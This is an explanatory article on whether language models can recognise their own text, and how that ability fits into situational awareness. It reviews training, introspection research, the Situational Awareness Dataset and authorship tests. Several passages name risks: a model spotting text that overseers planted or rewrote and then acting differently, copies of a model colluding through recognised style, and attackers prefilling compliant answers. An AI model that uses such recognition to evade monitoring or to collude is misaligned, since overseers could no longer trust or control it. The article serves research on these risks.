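# Self-recognition of own text as a component of situational awareness in language models

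## What self-recognition and situational awareness mean for a language model

A language model is a program that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in, together with its ability to draw conclusions from that knowledge and act on them. Self-recognition is the narrower ability to tell text the model itself produced from text produced by a person or another model. Researchers usually measure it with an authorship test, in which they show a model some text and ask whether the model wrote it, or which part the model wrote.

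A language model mostly cannot answer that question by searching its memory, as a person can, because of how developers train it and the form in which it receives a conversation.

### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This random choice is called sampling. Because of sampling, a model will usually answer the same question differently the second time, so it cannot tell whether a text is its own by answering again and comparing the two.

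Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compute it in nats as H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible tokens. Suppose that after "They counted the votes, and the motion" only two tokens are possible, "passed" and "failed". If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two tokens. It falls to 0.33 nats if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.06 nats if they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero if the model is certain.

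The surprise of the next token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.9 and "failed" 0.1, their surprises are 0.11 and 2.30 nats. When the model samples the token itself, the average surprise equals the entropy of its distribution, about 0.33 nats (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30). Another writer's text can average higher or lower. Someone who always wrote "passed" would average 0.11 nats, less than the model's own samples, so low surprise alone does not prove that the model wrote a text.

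### Base models and post-training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of existing text. They adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in each document. A model with only this training is a base model. The documents come from many kinds of writer, so the model has to be able to continue a legal brief, a recipe or a forum argument in a voice that isn't its own. G. and Lindsey point out that pretraining also contains no feedback. The next token always comes from the document, whatever the model predicted, so its output never affects the text it sees next.

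Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage, which makes the steps easy to see. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two much shorter stages on selected text. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked-out reasoning into the later base training, so the base model had already seen assistant-like text before post-training began.

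The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through three steps of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations to predict the assistant's replies token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts probability from the worse towards the better. SFT and DPO typically use replies prepared in advance, often by other writers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes the replies itself, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human ratings or from a simple check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the preceding Olmo generation, gives the example of rewarding a reply to a mathematics problem only if the answer is correct.

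Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe post-training as teaching the model to play one particular character, the Assistant, out of the many a base model can continue. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) notes that the standard procedure computes its loss, the error that training reduces, only on the Assistant's tokens. The model sees the user's words as context but isn't directly trained to produce them.

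### Roles and the missing memory

A language model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, called the context. A fixed format, the chat template, joins the separate messages into this string and puts a marker before each to show whose it is. There are usually three roles: System for the developer's instructions, User for the person, and Assistant for the model's replies. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the context as a short-term store that keeps every turn word for word and that the model rereads at every step. The model's turns and the user's turns have the same form in the context, apart from the role marker.

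A language model loses its context when a conversation ends, and chatting does not change its weights, so the next conversation starts with no trace of the last. Some products offer a "memory", but it works by pasting saved notes into the new context, where they are text like any other. Within a conversation, nothing records whether the model sampled a token or a person typed it, and the model's computation is the same in both cases if the tokens are the same. The model therefore has to infer authorship from the role markers or from the text's style, its content, and how well it matches what the model would have written at that point.

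Text is on-policy for a model if that same model sampled it ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions). A prefill is text that someone else has placed in the model's own turn, typically the first words of a reply, for the model to continue. G. and Lindsey show that whether text is on-policy depends on the context as well as the words. They asked a model to describe haggis and kept the opening, "Haggis is". They then asked the model to think of a food and placed those words at the start of its reply. They count the words as off-policy in the second reply because the model had written them in response to a different request.

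The role a text appears in and its real origin can thus come apart:

| | The model sampled it | Someone else wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| In an Assistant message | The ordinary course of a chat | A prefill, or an edited history |
| In a User message | An old answer pasted back in | What users ordinarily type |

Experiments use role markers in different ways. Li and colleagues put the same text into an Assistant, a User and a System message and ask the model who wrote it. The correct answer is whatever the role marker indicates, even if the model didn't write the text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, test whether a model can identify text it actually wrote. In one of their formats, two replies appear as earlier Assistant turns, one by the model and one by a different model, and the model has to pick out its own. The role marker doesn't help here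 because both replies carry the Assistant marker. A model could therefore do well in the first experiment and fail the second, although both results would be called self-recognition.

### Three meanings of "my text"

The question "Did you write this?" is also ambiguous about what "you" refers to. In the narrowest sense, a text is the model's own if the model generated it earlier in the same conversation. The context then includes a record of the text, with role markers that normally identify its author correctly.

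In a wider sense, a model's own text includes text from another copy of the same model, with identical weights but a different conversation. Most authorship tests use this sense. St. Amand and colleagues tell the model that one of two responses was "originally produced by you in another conversation", and in all five earlier studies they compare, "self" meant the same model. The copy taking the test has no record of that other conversation, so it has to identify the author from the text.

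The widest of the three senses counts any model in the same family as "self". Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with reasoning and non-reasoning versions, and Olmo 3.1 Think came from a longer run of reinforcement learning in the same line. The experimenter has to decide whether an answer from Olmo 3 Think counts as Olmo 3.1 Think's own. The decision changes the score, because a model that identifies text from another model in its family as its own is wrong in the second sense and right in the third. St. Amand and colleagues list an even broader possibility, in which "self" covers all AI-written text.

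Self-recognition is further complicated by the model's ability to write in different characters. The same weights can also answer as a pirate if instructed to in the system message. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that apparent self-recognition is recognition of the Assistant. If that is right, the model would only partly recognise the pirate's lines as its own, even though it wrote them.

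### Situational awareness

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, trace the phrase "situational awareness" to Mica Endsley's studies of human operators, where it meant perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, understanding them, and projecting their state into the near future. Endsley interrupted people in simulated air battles to ask about their altitude, their heading and the enemy, which mostly tested their knowledge of the world outside themselves.

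In AI safety, the term "situational awareness" came to focus on the model itself. In July 2022, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* used it for a cluster of skills: referring to and making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the forces that shaped one, knowing one's position relative to actors who may have power over one, and understanding how one's actions affect them. Cotra treated situational awareness as a spectrum. Computer-controlled characters in video games are at the bottom, since they show no sign of registering a world outside the game. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, ranks only slightly higher, because it could state that OpenAI had trained it but could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. Laboratory mice, dogs and schoolchildren come next, in that order, and a student who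 knows how a professor's politics affect grading ranks higher still.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) defined situational awareness as a single skill, that of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the model itself and the context it is running in, and using that knowledge to choose actions. Their examples include knowing which behaviour human supervisors are looking for, which interface the model is using, and how other copies of it might be deployed. They stress that behavioural tests can measure this skill and that it should not be confused with awareness as philosophers or psychologists use the term. In a later revision, they reported that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about topics such as its architecture and training.

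*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the strictest of the early definitions. Under this definition, a model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, it can recognise which of those stages it is currently in, and this knowledge is self-locating. The paper illustrates the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know everything about how developers test models and not use that knowledge because it has not realised that it is such a model.

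Berglund and colleagues also asked where a model would get this knowledge. Pretraining exposes it to papers and code about language models but rewards it only for predicting human documents. Fine-tuning on human feedback rewards it for accurate statements about itself, but this is a tiny share of the training and may add few new concepts. In 2023, they judged that base models at GPT-3's level did not meet the second or third condition.

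Later writers mostly use a looser definition, summarised in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), in which the model has knowledge of itself, makes inferences about its situation, and acts on both. A model that knows its own name and maker has some self-knowledge. If it works out from the wording of a prompt that it is probably in a test, it is making an inference about its situation, and if it answers differently as a result, it is acting on that inference.

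### Where self-recognition fits

None of the three early definitions mentions recognising one's own text. Cotra's "yourself as distinct from the rest of the world" comes closest, while Berglund and colleagues' conditions concern the development process. Later authors differ on how this ability relates to situational awareness. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, includes it among its tests. G. and Lindsey call the implicit recognition of on-policy text "one ingredient of situational awareness", arguing that a model must know that its outputs become its own later inputs to understand its circumstances. St. Amand and colleagues are more cautious, describing a capability that could increase situational awareness. The *AI Awareness* review classifies recognition of one's past responses as self-awareness and reserves "situational" for knowledge of the environment.

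The disagreement is partly about labels, but a case that St. Amand and colleagues raise shows why a firm boundary is hard to draw. Developers who do not trust a model may have a weaker, trusted model rewrite some of its output, or may plant text in its context to see how it reacts. A model that could tell the planted text from its own would be using knowledge of how it writes, which is knowledge of itself. It could then infer that someone had intervened, which is knowledge of its situation, and it might behave differently as a result. Self-recognition therefore belongs to the first of the three parts and contributes to the other two.

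Self-recognition is part of situational awareness, however, only if the knowledge is self-locating. GPT-4.1 might accurately sort texts into those typical of GPT-4.1 and those not, as an outside expert on style could, without identifying itself as GPT-4.1. It would then be like an amnesiac who reads about himself in a newspaper without realizing that he is the person described.

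## Why recognising one's own text might count as self-knowledge

The main argument for counting self-recognition as self-knowledge is that a chat model's outputs become its later inputs. The model therefore partly controls what it will read, and it understands its situation better if it knows which parts of the context it wrote.

### What a model could learn by recognising its text

A model that recognises its own text could learn that it is acting. A base model continuing a transcript predicts what somebody else said, whereas an assistant continuing its own reply produces words that go to a person or run as a command, even though the tokens may look the same. G. and Lindsey distinguish simulation, in which a model predicts a character's words, from enaction, in which it treats those words as its own actions. They suggest that an acting model might do better to settle on a plan and keep the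 randomness of sampling low, which would be a poor way to predict other people.

A model that recognises its own style could also tell when it is reading text written by a copy of itself. When several AI agents work together, one copy's output may reach another as a user message or a file. From the style, the second copy could infer that the writer probably shares its dispositions and will behave much as it would. St. Amand and colleagues warn that copies could then collude without any explicit channel between them.

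Finally, a model might notice that someone has changed the record of what it said. Attackers sometimes prefill the start of a compliant answer so that the model will continue with harmful content. G. and Lindsey point out that a model could defend itself against this if it could tell that it had not written the opening. The same ability would also complicate safety research that relies on prefills, since the model may behave differently after a prefill than it would naturally.

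Li and colleagues compare recognising one's own text with a basic ability that nearly all animals have, which is to process signals they produce differently from signals that come from outside. This is why a singing cricket responds less to its own chirps and people cannot tickle themselves. Far fewer species recognise themselves in a mirror. Li and colleagues define a "functional self" as the capacity to distinguish information belonging to one's own role from information that comes from elsewhere. They separate this from subjective experience, which has no accepted outside test, and from intelligence, which does not require a model of one's own role. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of language models' cognitive abilities, makes a similarly modest claim, calling self-recognition a "minimal form of self-awareness".

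In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) give a different argument, that a model must recognise an output to take ownership of it, and must take ownership of it to be accountable and therefore trusted. This seems too strong. People are answerable for letters they have forgotten writing if the record is good enough, and a server log is better evidence of which model wrote a text than the model's own judgement. Accountability may require a model to accept authorship when shown the log, but it could do that without being able to recognise its own text.

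### Sorting without a self

The simplest objection is that a program can sort texts by author with no notion of self. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on sequences of two to five characters, and it usually identified which of two models had written a piece of code. When GPT-5 had to tell its own code from that of another model, Grok 4 Fast, it was right 81.9% of the time. A rule that always chose the longer program was right 97.5% of the time, and following that rule requires no self-knowledge. A language model could likewise score well by relying on a superficial cue, or by claiming whichever text seemed better.

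Barkhordar and Thapa also show that telling two styles apart is different from identifying whose they are. They asked judges which of two programs a named model had written, then asked the same about the other model. A judge that picks a different program each time has consistently assigned the two programs to different models, which would happen half the time by guessing. On some pairs, judges could tell the styles apart but attributed them to the wrong models. A model that did this with its own text would consistently attribute the other model's text to itself and score close to zero, even though it could distinguish the two.

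A model can also know what it is without knowing its own style. Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine always named the right model family, while GLM-4.5 was right half the time and otherwise said it was Claude. Yet the same models mostly failed to recognise their own text. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because of the construction "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written the text, and it used "not merely" much more often than Claude did. Similarly, people often fail to recognise a recording of their own voice, even though they know who they are.

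An authorship score therefore cannot settle whether a model has self-knowledge, in either direction. What matters is how the model arrived at its answer.

### Three routes to a correct answer

Suppose a tester shows GPT-4.1 a text that the model wrote, and it correctly identifies the text as its own. It could have relied on learned facts, privileged access or role markers.

A model can use learned facts to recognise its own text by combining "GPT-4.1 writes like this" with "I am GPT-4.1". It can get both facts from training or from the prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of something a model can truthfully say without introspecting, since its developers probably put it in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. The reasoning is still self-locating, like the amnesiac's when he realises who he is. Recognition of this kind would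 show that the model can apply public knowledge to itself, but not that it knows anything about itself that a well-read outsider doesn't.

This route can fail at either step. A system prompt that gave GPT-4.1 another model's name might lead it to claim that model's texts as its own. Knowledge of the style is also hard to acquire, because most of a model's pretraining data dates from before the model existed. In one of Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because, it said, OpenAI had not released it yet. A new model would have to rely on texts from earlier related models, or on whatever it learned about its own writing in post-training.

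A model can also reason more vaguely that "this sounds like an AI assistant, and I am an AI assistant." This distinguishes its own text from human writing but not from other models' writing. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found something similar when they asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The predictions seemed to draw on a general theory of AI assistants and on little that was specific to each model.

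Privileged access means knowing something about oneself in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. Under the paper's strict definition for language models, a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can reliably recover the fact because its internal states encode it, and an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot.

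A model's own probabilities might count as self-knowledge because they give it information about how surprising it finds a text. However, low surprise is not enough to show that the model wrote the text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct finds famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very easy to predict and still correctly denies having written them. To recognise its own text, the model would have to compare its surprise with what it would expect if someone else had written the text.

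A model might also recognise its own text by checking what it had intended to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prefilled a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 with an out-of-place word, "bread". When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. Lindsey then inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at a point before the reply, and the model now accepted the word as intended. The model evidently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word. This can work only within a single conversation, because a copy of the model that sees the text elsewhere doesn't have those activations. If the copy also sees the original prompt, however, it could form a new plan and compare the text with that.

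Success by privileged access would come closest to the ordinary meaning of self-knowledge, but it might still not count. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including judging whether a film review is positive, and no one calls that introspection. They would also want evidence that the model represents its internal state as its own. A model that says "mine" whenever its surprise at a text falls below some threshold would be using private information without representing that information as being about itself. Lindsey's criteria for introspection also exclude anything a model could infer by reading its own output. Recognising a text by how surprising it is is a borderline case, because the model uses private information about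 a public text.

A model can most easily recognise its own messages by their Assistant marker, and some models also internally mark messages in their own role. Recognising text this way would show that the model keeps track of its place in the conversation, which is a functional self in Li and colleagues' sense and part of knowing one's situation. It would not show whether the model knows how it writes, just as recognising a letter by its signature does not show whether the reader knows the handwriting. Anyone who could see the markers would do equally well. This method also fails when someone has edited the record, which is when recognition would be most useful.

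### The test for privileged access

Researchers separate privileged access from learned facts by asking whether a model recognises itself better than an equally capable and equally informed model recognises it. Binder and colleagues introduced this comparison for predicting behaviour. They fine-tuned one model, M1, to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether its next number in a sequence would be odd or even, and a second model, M2, on the same kind of facts about M1. If M1 still predicted its own behaviour better than M2 did on new tasks, it must have been using something that the training examples did not contain. With Llama 3.1 70B as M1 and the more capable GPT-4o as M2, M1's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points.

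An authorship version would give the outsider the same texts, the prompts that produced them and samples of the model's writing, and ask it which text the model wrote. Only the model's lead over the outsider would count as evidence of privileged access. The comparison matters because outsiders can be very good at this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that the best models name the right lab for about 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model might therefore recognise its own text 95% of the time without having any private knowledge.

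The hard part is choosing a fair outsider to compare the model with. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the model to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine someone taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person learns that they have a fever, but so would anyone else who read the thermometer. In their experiment, models wrote a sentence and then said whether their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, was high or low. Other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence did just as well.

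*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further problem that M1 might outperform the other model because their training data differed, without any introspection. Comparing M1 with a very similar model would remove this confound, but a near-copy would assign nearly the same probabilities to a text, so it would share much of the information that was supposed to be private to M1. This would make a real advantage harder to detect.

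So far the test has given mixed results for predicting behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. A null result is also weak evidence when a model has almost nothing private to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in their capability evaluation was specific to the individual model, because largely the same subjects were hard for all the models.

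### How the number of possible authors changes the answer

Even a model with good evidence about a text may be right to deny writing it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* interprets authorship judgements as an implicit likelihood-ratio test, in which the model compares how probable the text is under its own policy with how probable it is under an alternative. Call this ratio L, and let π be the probability, before reading, that the text is the model's own. By Bayes' rule, the probability after reading is

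P(own | text) = πL / (πL + 1 − π).

Suppose the text is six times as likely under the model's own policy as under the alternatives, so L = 6. With ten equally likely authors, π is 0.1 and the probability that the model wrote the text is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. With two equally likely authors, π is 0.5 and the probability rises to 3 / (3 + 0.5), or 86%.

| Equally likely authors | Chance it is the model's own, before reading | After reading, with L = 6 | More probable answer |
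|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | Yes |
| 4 | 25% | 67% | Yes |
| 7 | 14% | 50% | Neither |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | No |

With N equally likely authors, "yes" is the better answer only if L is greater than N − 1. A ratio of six is weak evidence, since it means the whole text is only 1.79 nats less surprising under the model's own policy (ln 6 = 1.79), or about 0.018 nats per token for a 100-token text. If the difference were 0.05 nats per token, L would be about 148. Even with ten authors, the probability that the model wrote the text would then be 94%, and it should answer "yes". The number of authors therefore matters most when the text is short or the other authors write very similarly.

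Researchers have used both kinds of pool. Bai and colleagues drew equally on ten models, so a model could score 90% by always answering "no". St. Amand and colleagues told each model that half the texts were its own. Suppose a model finds L = 6 for every one of its own texts and always gives the more probable answer. It would answer "no" to all of them in the ten-author test and "yes" to all of them in the other. It would seem to have no self-recognition in the ten-author test, even though reading each text had raised the probability from 10% to 40%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on own text and on other text, would not reveal this either, since a model that always says "no" scores 50%. The evidence would appear only in the probability the model gave to "yes".

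In their main condition, Bai and colleagues did not tell the models who the possible authors were, so each model had to supply its own π. The answer also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one trial, GPT-5's reasoning leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. A model with a 90% threshold for claiming a text would answer "no" even if it put the probability that it wrote the text at 86%.

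## How the Situational Awareness Dataset tests self-recognition

In July 2024, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published *Me, Myself, and AI*, which introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark, or standard set of tests for comparing models. Chen and colleagues report that it has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. All of them test behaviour by having the model answer a question or follow an instruction, then marking the response right or wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, a database page with answers from 24 models, lists the categories, which contain 16 tasks in total.

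| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Facts | Answer questions about itself and about language models |
| Influence | Judge what it can and cannot bring about in the world |
| Introspection | Predict its own output, or count the tokens in a text |
| Stages | Say whether a text comes from training, testing or deployment |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from human writing |
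| ID-leverage | Follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is |
| Anti-imitation | Follow instructions that it cannot satisfy by imitating ordinary text |

### How the questions work

Each model needs self-recognition questions about its own writing, so the questions cannot come from a ready-made list. *AwarenessBench* reuses the design and describes it in detail. The model is given the first 128 characters of a human text, roughly twenty words, and asked to continue it. Its continuation is then paired with the original human one. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) lists the EU's AI Act and Reddit among the sources of the human texts.

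The model later sees both continuations, attributed to two unnamed entities, with no record of having written one of them. For a "who" question, it has to say which entity it is. For a "groups" question, it sees another pair of texts by the same two entities and has to match each text to its author. Both kinds have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The prompts ask for a single letter, so the model can't reason in writing.

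A model can answer the groups questions just by sorting texts by style, without any notion of self. St. Amand and colleagues, who gave no examples in their own prompts, point out that when a test includes examples, a model can partly solve it by continuing the pattern.

The who questions come closer to testing self-recognition than the groups questions do, but averaging the two scores mixes different abilities. A model that sorted every pair correctly but guessed which author it was would get 100% on the groups questions and 50% on the who questions, an average of 75%. A model that sorted every pair correctly but always mistook the human's writing for its own would get 100% and 0%, an average of 50%, the same as a model that guessed every time.

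Recognising one's own continuation of a text is also harder than recognising one's own summary of an article, according to Ackerman and Panickssery and to Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Cognitive Surgery*. One likely reason is that a continuation has to match someone else's voice. The *AwarenessBench* paper compares the test to telling one's own painting from a Van Gogh. A closer comparison would be a painter who completed an unfinished Van Gogh in the same style and later had to tell that version from the original.

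Scores are hard to compare between models because each model writes half of its own test, and a model that imitates people well makes the test harder for itself. Suppose one model continues the AI Act in convincing legal prose, while another starts to sound like a chat assistant. The second model could score higher without being any better at recognising its own text.

### Results on the models of 2024

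Later papers describe the original results as mixed. According to St. Amand and colleagues, multiple models scored above chance. Ackerman and Panickssery add that these were several of the larger models, and that Llama-2-7b-chat, which has only 7 billion weights, did not. That model did succeed in a summary test that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published in 2024, so it may have failed on SAD more because the continuations were difficult than because it completely lacked the ability.

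Success also depended on the prompt. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *SAD*, a ready-to-run implementation in a public collection of model tests, describes several versions of the instructions. The plain version gives no background, while another reminds the model that it is a large language model. The Stanford database includes self-recognition questions with this reminder. On a who question, the reminder supplies part of the self-locating knowledge being tested, so a higher score might only mean that the model could already tell the texts apart but had not applied this to itself.

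The scoring rule can also pull results towards chance. According to Inspect Evals, an answer in an unusable form earns the same credit as an average guess:

score = (correct + r × invalid) / (correct + invalid + wrong),

where r is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model gives 45 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 40 unusable ones to 100 self-recognition questions, perhaps because it often insists that it cannot know. With r = 0.5, its score is (45 + 20) / 100, or 65%, although it was right on 75% of the questions it answered. A model that refused every question would score exactly 50%.

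A good score shows only that a model can choose between two texts. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed models one text at a time from a mixture of the model's own texts and human texts. Qwen3-8B was right only 46% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B only 45%.

### Recognising itself or recognising AI writing

SAD compares a model's text only with human text, so a model can pass by recognizing AI writing in general. A model that did this would score just as well if the experimenter secretly replaced its text with another model's.

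Ackerman and Panickssery tried comparisons of this kind with Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 1,000 texts from SAD and longer excerpts than Laine and colleagues used. The model could tell its own continuations from human ones but not from those of other AI models. Success on SAD therefore did not require knowing its own style, at least for this model.

They also showed the chat model one text at a time and measured how often it gave a higher probability to "yes, I wrote this" after its own continuation than after the human one. It did so 65.8% of the time, while the base model, tested the same way on its own continuations, scored 48.5%, which is no better than chance. They take the gap as evidence that the chat model learned about its own writing in post-training, because a sense of what human text looks like would alone have been expected to help the base model just as much.

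That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. A base model's continuations are probably closer to human writing than a chat model's, so the base model may have had a harder test. Post-training could also have taught the chat model how AI assistants write in general, which would explain why it could distinguish its own text from human text but not from other models' text.

A model might also recognise the human text. The AI Act and many Reddit posts are public, so a model may have seen the original passage in training. It could then identify the real continuation and pick the other text as its own by elimination. Li and colleagues' review *AI Awareness* lists data contamination among the general problems of awareness tests. Having each model write fresh text stops it from memorising the answers, but it may still have memorised the human half of each pair.

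In a pilot study for *AwarenessBench*, all three human participants answered every self-recognition question correctly. They presumably judged the benchmark's existing text pairs rather than their own writing. If so, they were distinguishing human text from AI text, not recognising text they had written.

The developers then dropped these questions from the main human study and gave people a fixed score of 100%. They also left out two of the other three self-awareness tests, so this assigned score makes up half of the human self-awareness score. Their finding that the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness therefore depends partly on the assigned score.

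The best models in Desai and colleagues' 2026 study named the right lab for about 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a strong model can tell who wrote a text without having written it. A high SAD score from a current model would therefore be even weaker evidence that it recognizes its own style.

### What the total score conceals

Researchers often report SAD results as a single number, which can hide large differences in self-recognition. The scores below are invented, and the total weights all seven categories equally.

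| Invented scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other six categories | 65% | 55% |
| Self-recognition | 30% | 90% |
| Total | 60% | 60% |

Model A usually takes the human's text for its own, while Model B nearly always chooses correctly, yet their totals are the same.

A rising total score is just as hard to interpret. With equal weights, even improving from 50% to 100% on self-recognition would add only about seven points. AI Digest's *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters* reports a rise of roughly 15 points over about a year on SAD-lite, a shorter version with 13 of the 16 tasks. At least about half of that rise must have come from other categories, and all of it may have.

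SAD-mini, the easiest version of the dataset to run, omits self-recognition. It has 2,904 multiple-choice questions from five tasks, which cover facts, influence and stages. Inspect Evals offers only this version. According to Inspect Evals, self-recognition is harder to include because the model must first generate its own test data. Model A would probably score higher than Model B on SAD-mini.

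TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a web page that tracks model scores, also uses SAD-mini, partly because the full benchmark is expensive to run. It lists scores of 67% for Claude 3 Opus, 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5. The page describes SAD as testing whether models recognise their own text, but none of the questions used for these scores test that ability.

According to Inspect Evals, models rank in much the same order on the different versions of SAD. SAD-mini is therefore a reasonable substitute for the full benchmark when comparing total scores, but not when comparing self-recognition scores, which have too little weight in the total to affect the ranking much.

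### Separate scores for newer models

*AwarenessBench*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, scores self-recognition separately. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 600 self-recognition questions that produced 1,200 scored answers per model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of 18 models to score above 50 on all 15 of the benchmark's abilities, including self-recognition. The other models each scored 50 or less on at least one ability, but not necessarily on self-recognition. A self-recognition score above 50% is weak evidence of skill on its own, because a model making 1,200 random guesses would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of runs.

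The *AwarenessBench* results also support looking at categories separately. The standard deviation across models was 6.5 points for the overall score and 6.8 to 9.6 points within the four groups of abilities. The developers conclude that an overall score can hide larger differences in particular areas. The newest models they tested date from August 2025, so their scores do not cover the models released in 2026.

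## Authorship tests and why their results disagree

The Situational Awareness Dataset tests whether models can tell their own text from human text, but not from other models' text. Published results for distinguishing between models range from nearly perfect recognition to guessing. The results differ partly because the tests differ. Many models also seem to use a quality heuristic, claiming a text as their own because it seems good, regardless of who wrote it. This makes strong models appear to recognise their own text and weak models appear unable to.

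### Opposite findings in 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarise news articles. The models wrote one sentence of at most 30 words for each XSUM article, and three or four short highlights for each CNN/DailyMail article. The researchers standardised punctuation and capital letters so that formatting would not reveal the author. Each model read an article with two summaries, one its own and the other by a different model or a person, and was asked which one it had written. The researchers asked each question twice, with the summaries in the opposite order the second time, and averaged the probability the model gave to the right answer.

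They also asked which summary the model preferred. This measures self-preference, a model's tendency, when judging, to rate its own text above other text.

| Average probability given to own summary | XSUM: "which did you write?" | XSUM: "which do you prefer?" | CNN: "which did you write?" | CNN: "which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
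| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Overall, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models found human summaries the easiest to rule out, and Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the two GPT models. On CNN articles, Llama 2 changed its answer for every pair when the order of the summaries was reversed, so its choice depended on their position. GPT-4 gave the same answer in both orders for 62% of the CNN pairs, and those answers were nearly always right.

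Recognition was weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. Llama 2's average probability for "yes, I wrote this" was between 71% and 73% for all four kinds of author, while GPT-4's was below 20% for all of them. Panickssery and colleagues still found some recognition in GPT-4, because they divided its probability of "yes" for its own summary by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" for both summaries. If GPT-4 gave 4% to its own summary and 2% to the other, its score would be 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%, although it would answer "no" both times. The score can detect a difference that doesn't show up in yes-or-no answers, but it doesn't measure how often the model would answer correctly.

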